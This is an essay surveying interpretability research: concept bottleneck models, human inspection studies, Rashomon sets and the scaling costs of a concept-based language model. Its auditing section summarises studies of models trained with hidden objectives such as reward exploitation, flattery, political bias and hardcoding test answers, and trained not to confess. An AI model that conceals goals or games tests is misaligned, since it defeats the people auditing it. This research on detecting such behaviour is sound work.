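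In one test on skin lesions, the model wrongly predicted a basal cell carcinoma, and the explanation listed "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the lesion didn't have. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could have found and fixed this error without knowing anything about neural networks. But the layers that compute the concept scores are still unreadable, so the dermatologist couldn't have learned why the model detected the nests.

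## Which kind of system do people inspect more successfully?

Researchers have given readable models to people, including doctors, and measured how they used the models. Other researchers have planted flaws in ordinary networks and asked people or AI agents to find them. The two kinds of experiment rarely use the same task, so their results are hard to compare.

### Pricing apartments with a clear model

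In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to price New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first of their four experiments had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Every version predicted the same price for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

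People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They didn't follow those predictions any more closely, though doing so would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who couldn't. This is surprising, because the formula showed that each extra bathroom raised the predicted price, which was a good clue to the error.

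The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with the clear version corrected its mistakes better than before. In the last experiment, a note pointed out the odd apartments, and the gap between the clear and opaque versions essentially disappeared. The researchers also reanalyzed the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight features with their weights had done worst at both guessing the model's predictions and pricing the apartments.

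Model size also affects how well people do on simpler tasks. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people run supposedly readable models by hand and work out how small changes to an input would affect the answer. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

### Doctors and blackjack players correct concepts

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting a concept bottleneck model's scores improves its accuracy, but a program made the corrections, using the true labels. Newer papers often do the same and call it "human intervention". *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a typical concept from the correct class to each image's description, which raises accuracy on the hardest classes by 12 to 14 percentage points, but choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*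 (2026) also makes its corrections automatically. It includes a useful control that shuffles which concept goes with which unit, and attributes the benefit of the corrections to the correct matching.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. The participants could move a slider for each of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and watch the model's diagnosis change.

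Seven of the twelve doctors moved a slider at least once. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Their own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the doctors who left the sliders alone. The changes often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues think the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. Leakage could have a similar effect, since correcting a score can erase other information the model was using.

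The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they moved a slider, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But the doctors may have moved the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. One version of the model was accurate. The other had learned aces and sevens from a different style of card and made more mistakes. The table gives the average share of moves that matched a standard strategy guide, leaving out the groups that also saw saliency maps:

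| What the player had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, but didn't use the sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, and used the sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players scored 74.4% without a model. Seeing the concepts improved accuracy, and the improvement just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Using the sliders made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped with the less accurate model, where there was more to correct. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders ever moved one. Each of the eight groups had about 13 people, so the numbers in the last two rows could easily change if the study were repeated.

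### Recognising a name is an easier job

Participants in the human study of Steerling-8B's concept names had a less demanding task than this, because they did not have to use a concept to predict or correct the model's output.

Guide Labs drew 100 concepts from across its library and asked people to name each one from its list of typical words. It collected 303 attempts, usually three per concept. In 27% of them, the annotator rated the list as borderline, neither recognisable nor incoherent. In a second round, eight annotators gave 1,025 ratings to possible names. They gave the Atlas names at least 4 out of 5 79% of the time, compared with 63% for names written by other people. In a direct comparison, the Atlas name had a 62% chance of scoring higher than a human one.

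Guide Labs calls this a pilot and says it doesn't certify every concept individually. The second round covered about one concept in a thousand.

### Hunting for a planted flaw

Most tests of post-hoc tools are auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly aiming to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. But a team that has learned the answer can't play again, so it's hard to repeat the game with different tools.

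In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

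With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI to write many openings of plain text for the suspect model to continue, which required no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, and steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because its answers then included false confessions of faults.

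Some individual results were better than the averages suggest. In one group of models with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With two of the tools that only sampled text, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Another model cheated by hardcoding the answers to test cases, and the autoencoder found features for the input format of programming contests. Like the apartment buyers, the agent had the relevant information but failed to use it. It asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

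The scoring is generous because one correct guess out of ten counts as success, while a hospital or regulator would also care about the other nine. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such test models are.

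### What do the tools add to questioning?

A model that describes its own rule accurately doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees. A model might, for example, approve a request only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models also learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and the rest got no training in explanation. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, plus one kind of extra evidence, and predicted its other decisions:

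| Extra evidence | Models with true explanations | Models with no explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote after "because" | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Estimated effect of each input on the decision | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

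True explanations were the most useful evidence, while false ones were slightly worse than having none. The same is presumably true of the names in a concept bottleneck. Effects estimated from the network's gradients were the only internal evidence that helped reliably. Autoencoder features mostly reflected what was in the input rather than which parts of it the model used to decide.

Planted rules are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. An AI predictor had to say in advance whether such an edit would change the behaviour. None of three tools for reading the model's internal values,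 sparse autoencoders included, improved its predictions. The tools often revealed both the concept and the behaviour but almost never a causal link between them. The test excluded tools designed to find causes by intervening on the model, such as activation patching.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study seems to have asked people to find the same flaws in a model with named concepts and in an ordinary model with post-hoc tools. The closest attempt, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used an AI auditor. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model to predict how stroke patients would fare. People usually consider two of them readable, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up values read from one graph per input and a few graphs for pairs of inputs. The other two were boosted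 trees and neural networks.

The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models, left eight others clean, and had GPT-6 Astra audit every model three times. A flaw might reverse the effect of age or underestimate the risk for one group of patients.

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Problems reported per run, clean models included |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
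| Boosted trees | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

The only flaw the auditor missed was in a logistic regression, the simplest of the four, but it was also the smallest reversal the researchers had planted. The auditor complained most about the boosting machine because its graphs consist of small steps, many of which it reported as faults. Of the reports a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test. Most of these described steps that were real but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described things that weren't in the model at all. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models.

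The auditor could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It never saw the regression's weights or the boosting machine's graphs, so the experiment compares how the models respond to test inputs, not how well anyone can read the models themselves.

Reading the weights might not have added much here. In a related experiment on simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026, *Computation, not weight access*) gave the same AI a calculator and either a network's weights or only its predictions. It found the planted relationships in all 39 runs, with or without the weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026, *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*) had Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks without running any code. It named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks but cleared only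 two of five healthy ones without being pressed for a verdict. These networks had a couple of dozen inputs at most, so an auditor could test them thoroughly from outside, which nobody can do with a large language model.

### A fairer test

Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by training pairs of bird classifiers on the same photographs, one with named concepts and one without, and keeping the pairs with nearly equal accuracy. In half the pairs, they would plant the same flaw in both models through the training data, for example by labelling blackbirds photographed in snow as crows. Some flaws should involve a named concept and others something that isn't named, like snow. Otherwise people could find flaws more easily in the model with named concepts only because its designers happened to choose the right ones. The researchers would check that both models in a pair made the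 planted mistake about equally often before anyone inspected them.

Inspectors would get an hour per model without knowing which ones had flaws. One group would use the named concepts and another the post-hoc tools. Two more groups would only be able to submit photographs and see the answers, because *AuditBench* and *Pando* show how much an auditor can learn that way. Each inspector could report up to three problems, and a program would check every report against the model. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

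| Group | Flaws found in 40 flawed models | False alarms on 40 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Named model, questions only | 16 | 8 |
| Named model, with its concepts | 26 | 16 |
| Ordinary model, questions only | 18 | 8 |
| Ordinary model, with post-hoc tools | 22 | 9 |

In this example, the named concepts help inspectors find ten more flaws but also cause eight more false alarms. The tools help them find four more flaws and cause one more false alarm. A team that can check each report in a minute would probably prefer the named model, but a hospital that has to take its system offline after every alarm might not. A fifth group could work with shuffled concept names to measure how badly wrong names mislead people.

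Forty flawed models per group would be too few, however. Researchers would need about 375 audits of flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between finding 65% of flaws and finding 55%. At an hour each, that is about 375 hours of expert time per group, which helps to explain why AI auditors are so popular. But researchers who use AI auditors still need more models. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, the three runs on a flawed model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so 72 audits gave only as much information as 24.

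## What does transparency cost in predictive power, and does the cost grow with scale?

A hospital might choose a stroke model that its staff can read, but its patients would be worse off if that model predicted less accurately. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that readable models are usually just as accurate as others when the data come in tables, such as medical records or loan applications, though researchers often assume they are less accurate.

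In 2007, Rudin began working on New York's power grid, predicting manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that complicated models did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team fix the data. Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, quotes Rudin as saying that accuracy then rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. Cleaner data might have helped the complicated models too, so this is better evidence that being able to read a model is useful than that simple models predict better.

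### Many models that fit equally well

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models usually have to be complicated, and called this the Occam dilemma. The same paper described the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. For many datasets, very different models make about equally good predictions. The Rashomon set is the collection of those models. If L(f) is the loss of a model f, and f* is the best model of the kind under consideration, the set contains every f for which

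L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a difference too small to care about.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set removes the Occam dilemma, because some of its many models are likely to be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee the set contains a simple model. Suppose a complicated model's estimate of disease risk rises and falls with each year of age, and any model that stays within 2 percentage points of that estimate at every age predicts about as well. If a model with one risk estimate for each of five age bands stays within those 2 points, it is also in the Rashomon set, and a doctor could memorise it.

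Noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, and 72% of one group and 68% of the other repay their loans. One model predicts 0.72 and 0.68, while a simpler one predicts 0.70 for everybody. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not), the models' average losses are 0.2096 and 0.2100. Nearly all of that loss comes from chance in whether individual borrowers repay. The bank would need about 8,400 borrowers before the gap between the models reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If everybody in one group repaid and nobody in the other did, a few borrowers would be enough to rule out the simpler model.

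*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts switch to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of these simpler models then turn out about equally good. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), this happens even when a complicated process produced the data.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman much the same thing in 2001. Hoadley's models performed equally well with 27 to 36 inputs, and a readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm and that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. Breiman's 1984 program for building decision trees chose each split by a rule of thumb and never optimised the whole tree. Newer programs can find small,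 accurate trees within minutes.

A large Rashomon set makes it harder to learn about the world from a readable model, because another model that predicts equally well might not use the variable this one relies on most. Rudin suggests checking which variables matter across the whole set.

### Additive models against boosted trees

A November 2026 benchmark partly supports Rudin. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) compared the explainable boosting machine, the readable model from the stroke study, with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. They also tested their own new method, MJBoost.

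| Test | Explainable boosting machine | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| 32 yes-or-no tasks, average AUC (higher is better) | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| 35 tasks of predicting a number, average rank among the three methods (1 is best) | 2.71 | 1.49 |
| House prices near Seattle, typical error | $105,300 | $100,600 |

The readable model answered yes-or-no questions essentially as well as LightGBM. It usually did worse at predicting numbers, though the comparison slightly favours LightGBM because the researchers tuned it and left the readable model on its default settings. They didn't test sparse decision trees.

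The readable model uses graphs of one or two inputs, so it struggles when three or more inputs act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also identifies this weakness. In an artificial test with a three-way interaction, the readable model's error was 0.206, compared with 0.017 for MJBoost, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. It also did much worse than MJBoost on simulated data about a ship's propulsion plant and a robot arm. This fits Rudin's theory rather well, because simulators produce little noise, which leaves less reason to expect a large Rashomon set.

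MJBoost can represent interactions among many inputs, and Cheon and colleagues can split its predictions exactly into readable graphs and an unreadable remainder. On the typical numerical task, the graphs accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the model's predictions. Dropping the remainder raised the error by only 4.1% on the typical task, but it made the error about 21 times as large on one task, predicting the frame rates of video games. A language model's residual may likewise matter a great deal even when it looks small.

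### Why the argument is weaker for images and text

Rudin doesn't apply the noise argument to images. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the correct label isn't a matter of luck, and complicated networks do predict better. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey that Rudin co-wrote, still argues that image networks can be readable without losing accuracy. It supports this with a list of designs, including Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck, so the claim depends on how well those designs work.

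Apart from any difference in noise, tables are easier to model transparently because a column such as "blood pressure" already has a meaning. A single pixel doesn't, so even a short formula would be hard to read if its inputs were pixels.

Rudin puts language in the same group as images. This seems right for questions with one correct answer, but less so for predicting the next word, because "The crowd cheered the late" could continue in many ways. But noise alone doesn't make simple models competitive. The bank needed 8,400 borrowers to tell its two models apart, while a language model trains on more than a trillion tokens, so even tiny advantages show up. A simple model would also have to come close to the complicated one, and nobody has found a page-sized model that predicts text nearly as well as a large network.

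### The price of a short concept list

A strict bottleneck with only the concepts "red wing" and "hooked beak" can't tell crows from ravens. If blackbirds, hawks, crows and ravens are equally common, a model with no leakage can average at most 75% accuracy, even if its concept scores are perfect. Adding the concept "wedge-shaped tail" raises the maximum to 100%.

Real bottlenecks vary in the same way. De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck with 278 concepts lost only three percentage points of accuracy on bird photographs, while Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained bottleneck with 22 concepts identified fewer than half of the birds. Leakage makes the accuracy loss from some bottlenecks look smaller than it is.

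Even with a complete list of concepts, the model would lose some predictive power, because it also has to predict the concepts correctly. If it predicted each of 22 concepts with 96% accuracy and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 22 right in only 41% of photographs. The second stage can often predict correctly despite a few mistakes, but not always.

### What a fixed offset means

Language models need a far longer list of concepts, and a loss of predictive power that is tolerable in a small model might become unacceptable in a large one. Guide Labs tested this by training four families of language model. Two used ordinary designs, one that generates text a token at a time and one that fills in blanks by diffusion. The other two added a concept module to those same designs.

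To find how each family improves with scale, the team fixed a budget of computing operations and trained four to six models of different sizes on it. A larger model uses more operations per token, so it sees less text for the same budget. Plotted against size, the loss forms a U, and the bottom of the U is the best loss that the budget can buy. The team repeated this for four budgets and fitted a line through the four lowest points on a graph with logarithmic axes. That line is a scaling law. A second version allows for a floor:

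loss = L∞ + A / P^α + B / D^β

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. The team fits the other constants to the results.

As an invented example of a fixed offset, suppose an ordinary model's loss is 2 + C^(−0.15), where C is compute in units of 10¹⁹ operations, and concepts add 0.05 to the loss at every scale. The last column gives the extra compute the concept model would need to match the ordinary one.

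| Compute (C) | Ordinary loss | Loss with concepts | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 1.4 times as much |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.0 times as much |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 4.4 times as much |

The gap in loss between the concept model and the ordinary model is fixed, which is much better than a gap that grows with scale. But closing it takes more and more compute, because each further improvement takes more than the last. Once the ordinary model's loss falls below 2.05, the concept model can't match it with any amount of compute.

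### Is Steerling-8B's offset fixed?

Guide Labs's paper reports different slopes for models with and without concepts, although the company's website says they improve at the same rate, with a small constant gap. For token-by-token models, the exponent that relates loss to compute is −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it is −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the concept models improve faster and would eventually overtake the others.

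Guide Labs doesn't believe this either. Every model in the experiment has the same list of concepts, so the concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models do unusually badly, so the improvement with size looks unusually steep. The shrinking share is a good reason to expect a modest loss of predictive power in large models, but it also makes the small models a poor basis for estimating that loss, which Guide Labs never quantifies.

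The experiments also span less than the claimed three orders of magnitude in compute. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and the concept models between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap by a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times more than the largest concept models in the experiments, and Guide Labs reports no version of it without concepts.

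The team forecast Steerling-8B's loss from the small models quite well. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61 and the result was 2.72, so the model typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than forecast. A straight line would have missed by 0.47. The forecast is useful to anyone planning a larger concept model, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts reduce predictive power.

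Guide Labs also found that its measures of readability improved with compute. Larger models detected concepts better, and more of each prediction passed through the concept channels. The trend was noisy, and Steerling-8B's coverage, which includes the unnamed concepts, was 0.876, below the forecast of 0.919.

### Steerling-8B against similar models

The other evidence for a low cost is a comparison with six open models of similar size. Guide Labs reports averages over seven tests. Two of these are maths tests, and the last column leaves them out:

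| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average of seven tests | Average without maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Steerling-8B scores 51.6%, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of the six other models, which is respectable for a model trained on less compute. But the six models' scores vary widely, and OLMo 2 is nearly 16 points ahead of Steerling-8B.

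Guide Labs also says that Steerling-8B beats models trained on comparable budgets. It beats two older models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, on the full average, but falls behind both when the maths tests are excluded. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, beats Steerling-8B with or without those tests. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% before mid-training and 44.4% after mid-training on a mixture with much more maths, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA 2.

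These gaps cannot all be attributed to the concepts. A badly chosen training schedule hid too much of the text late in pretraining, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak before recovering in mid-training. On the other hand, Steerling-8B had well-filtered training text that LLaMA 2 lacked, which could hide some of the performance lost to the concepts. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept module would isolate the module's effect.

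### Do the unnamed channels keep the cost low?

Steerling-8B's residual restores whatever the concepts leave out, so the concept module adds a way to read the transformer's activations without blocking any of them. This constrains the model much less than a strict bottleneck would.

To see how much the residual helps, the team trained versions of a smaller model with and without it. The version without it had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Guessing would score 25%, so its improvement over chance was little more than half as large. By contrast, Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B did little harm on several tasks. Perhaps the residual matters more during training than afterwards, or perhaps larger models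 need it less.

In the experiments, increasing the number of unnamed concepts from three to five times the number of named ones made no measurable difference, and storing them more compactly didn't hurt performance either. But Guide Labs doesn't report results for a model without unnamed concepts, so nobody knows how well Steerling-8B would predict text from its 33,732 named concepts alone. The small loss in predictive power it reports is for adding readable concepts to a model that can still use unreadable information.

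### Paying for the labels

Named concepts also need labelled examples. Labelling 112 attributes on each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers, which is laborious but possible by hand. Labelling the roughly 11 billion passages in Steerling-8B's training text by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 15,000 working years, several times what Cyc's staff spent writing rules.

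Machines make this labelling affordable. Guide Labs gives no price, but we can roughly estimate the compute. The model that labelled the full text has about 0.6 billion parameters, and running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For 1.5 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. A larger model also helped create the concept list, but it worked on a much smaller sample. For their bird model, De Santis and colleagues needed GPT-4.1 to label roughly 11,000 grids of pictures.

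The cheap labels are less reliable, as the ratings of Atlas showed. Guide Labs fixed its list of named concepts before training, so adding one later would mean labelling text for it and training the model further.

### Weight sparsity and the distance to the frontier

Weight-sparse transformers need no concept labels, but they take far more compute to train. This is partly because AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros save little time. Steerling-8B's pretraining used 320 chips for about three weeks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, so one of similar ability would need the same chips for roughly six to 58 years. In the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers behind the sparse models accepts that the method can't itself scale to frontier models, but hopes that fully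 understanding a small model, about as capable as the original GPT-1, would show researchers how to understand the next one.

Steerling-8B is much larger than earlier language models with named concepts, but it is still far behind frontier models. Most of the models in Guide Labs' comparison, which date from 2023 to early 2025, outperform it. It solves 8.5% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, while the strongest general models of late 2026 can complete substantial programming projects. Much of this gap comes from compute and training data, including a shortage of code that Guide Labs noticed only at the end of pretraining. Guide Labs considers a frontier model with a concept module feasible and expects the module to take up less than 1% of the parameters, but nobody has yet trained such a model.

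## Can a system that knows as much as a large language model be readable at all?

Steerling-8B attaches 33,732 names to a transformer that nobody can read. Some people suspect that any system that knows as much about the world as a large language model will be hard to read, whatever its parts are.

### Where is "tires are usually black" stored?

Steven Byrnes described a dilemma in a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). Suppose somebody builds a powerful AI from code that people can read. If the code contains the fact that tires are usually black, it also has to cover the tires that aren't black, the black ones that look brown with mud, and millions of similar details, so it becomes about as complicated as the world. If the code doesn't contain that fact, it must be a program that learns about tires by itself. That program could be short and clear, but so was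 the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and hardly anyone calls GPT-3 readable.

Byrnes doesn't think a much smaller model would help. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A person might manage to study a model with 175,000, but an average adult knows 20,000 words, so the model would have fewer than nine parameters for each word and everything the adult knows about what it refers to.

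Two years earlier, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) had made a broader case in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. 1a3orn was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who blame the opacity of neural networks on their matrices, which are huge tables of numbers, and want developers to use something else. 1a3orn doubts that anything better exists, because evolution has only ever produced intelligence by connecting huge numbers of similar units, and neural networks overtook decades of work on other designs within a few years. Matrices may also be easier to study than any other way of connecting units. Biological neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of one connection in a network of physical parts could be a major job.

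1a3orn expects that any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 will be hard to interpret at first, because it has to represent everything people write about. This seems likely, though no other kind of model predicts text well enough to test it. 1a3orn also claims that the difficulty has almost nothing to do with deep learning. This claim is harder to defend, because OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers predicted Python code as well as ordinary ones did, with much smaller circuits. Both kinds of transformer were predicting the same kind of text, so the difference must come from how they store what they know.

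### From a short program to noise

Wyeth considers the old hope that someone will write one elegant algorithm for intelligence and that its elegance will make it safe. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm may exist, but expects it to look like noise once it has learned enough.

Compression is one reason a system that knows this much might be unreadable. Wolff's program replaced each "redwing" with a single symbol, which removed that repetition from the text. If a program removed every regularity, the result would look random to anyone who didn't know how to decode it. A zipped novel looks random too, but anyone with the right software can open it. A designer who wants readable knowledge has to accept a file longer than the shortest possible version.

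Wyeth also cites Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. An engineer who kept improving the program would never arrive at a final, tidy version. Those problems are very artificial, though. A commenter under the post explains that the faster programs gain their speed by storing answers that no general method can work out.

### Legg's theorem

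Wyeth's most precise support comes from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the start of a sequence and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it always guesses right.

The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity K(p) of a predictor p is likewise the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. The theorem is:

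if p is in Pₙ, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

The proof builds a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor guesses. Take a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw:

| Sequence so far | Guess | Actual next digit |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1010…, which is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to flip its guesses, so it is at most c bits longer than the predictor. A short predictor therefore always fails on some sequence that has a short program. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it fails on must be more complex than n, so p must be at least about n bits long.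 Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough to learn all of these sequences.

### What follows for language models?

The theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, so less follows from it than people sometimes suggest. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. A language model has to predict text, so it doesn't matter if it fails on a sequence designed to defeat it.

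Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit a computer can produce within 2ⁿ steps. This predictor tries all programs up to a certain length and uses one that fits the digits so far. After 100 digits it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, more than 10⁶⁰ steps in total, so nobody could use it. Legg notes that a version of the theorem still holds if complexity includes running time. In practice, a very powerful predictor has to be either long or too slow to use.

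The amount of information a model must store to answer from memory gives a better idea of the length. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a way to connect language models to databases, cites research estimating that a model can store about two bits of fact per parameter. A model the size of Steerling-8B could then hold up to 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. That is about as much as 2,000 long novels in plain text, which is more than anyone is going to read, in any notation.

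Legg also proves in the same paper that above some complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. This rules out proving that a powerful AI is a universal learner, but not proving narrower properties, such as that a program never opens a network connection.

### Is it enough to read one entry at a time?

Length and complexity don't determine whether a system is readable. Suppose a city's telephone directory lists a million random seven-digit numbers. No program much shorter than 23 million bits can print them all, but because the names are in alphabetical order, a reader who keeps halving the remaining pages can find any entry in about 20 steps and understand it. A programmer could write Legg's short predictor in about a page, but nobody could say what it would guess next without running it.

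The AI safety researcher Ruthenis gave a similar answer to critics who cited Legg's theorem, arguing that Wikipedia is far too big to keep in anyone's head, but people use it easily because they only look up what they need.

The facts in a language model interact, however, unlike the entries in a directory. Someone could therefore read every part of the model and still not follow the whole, as with the hospital's decision tree. Reading one entry at a time is enough to check or correct a fact, but not to show that a model will never do something.

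Some of a model's facts can be stored in a database outside the network. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models together with such a database. Suppose a training text says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. The program fetches "Warsaw" from the database and leaves that word out of the training loss, so the network isn't trained to memorise the city but still learns to make the lookup. Zhao and colleagues report that their models compete with much larger ones on standard benchmarks. Anyone can read or edit the database. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the fixed table format with a searchable index of pieces of text, and the model learns when to consult it.

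This partly answers Byrnes. "Black" could be an entry under "tires, usual colour", where an editor could correct it. But the weights would probably still encode how mud changes the colour and when colour matters.

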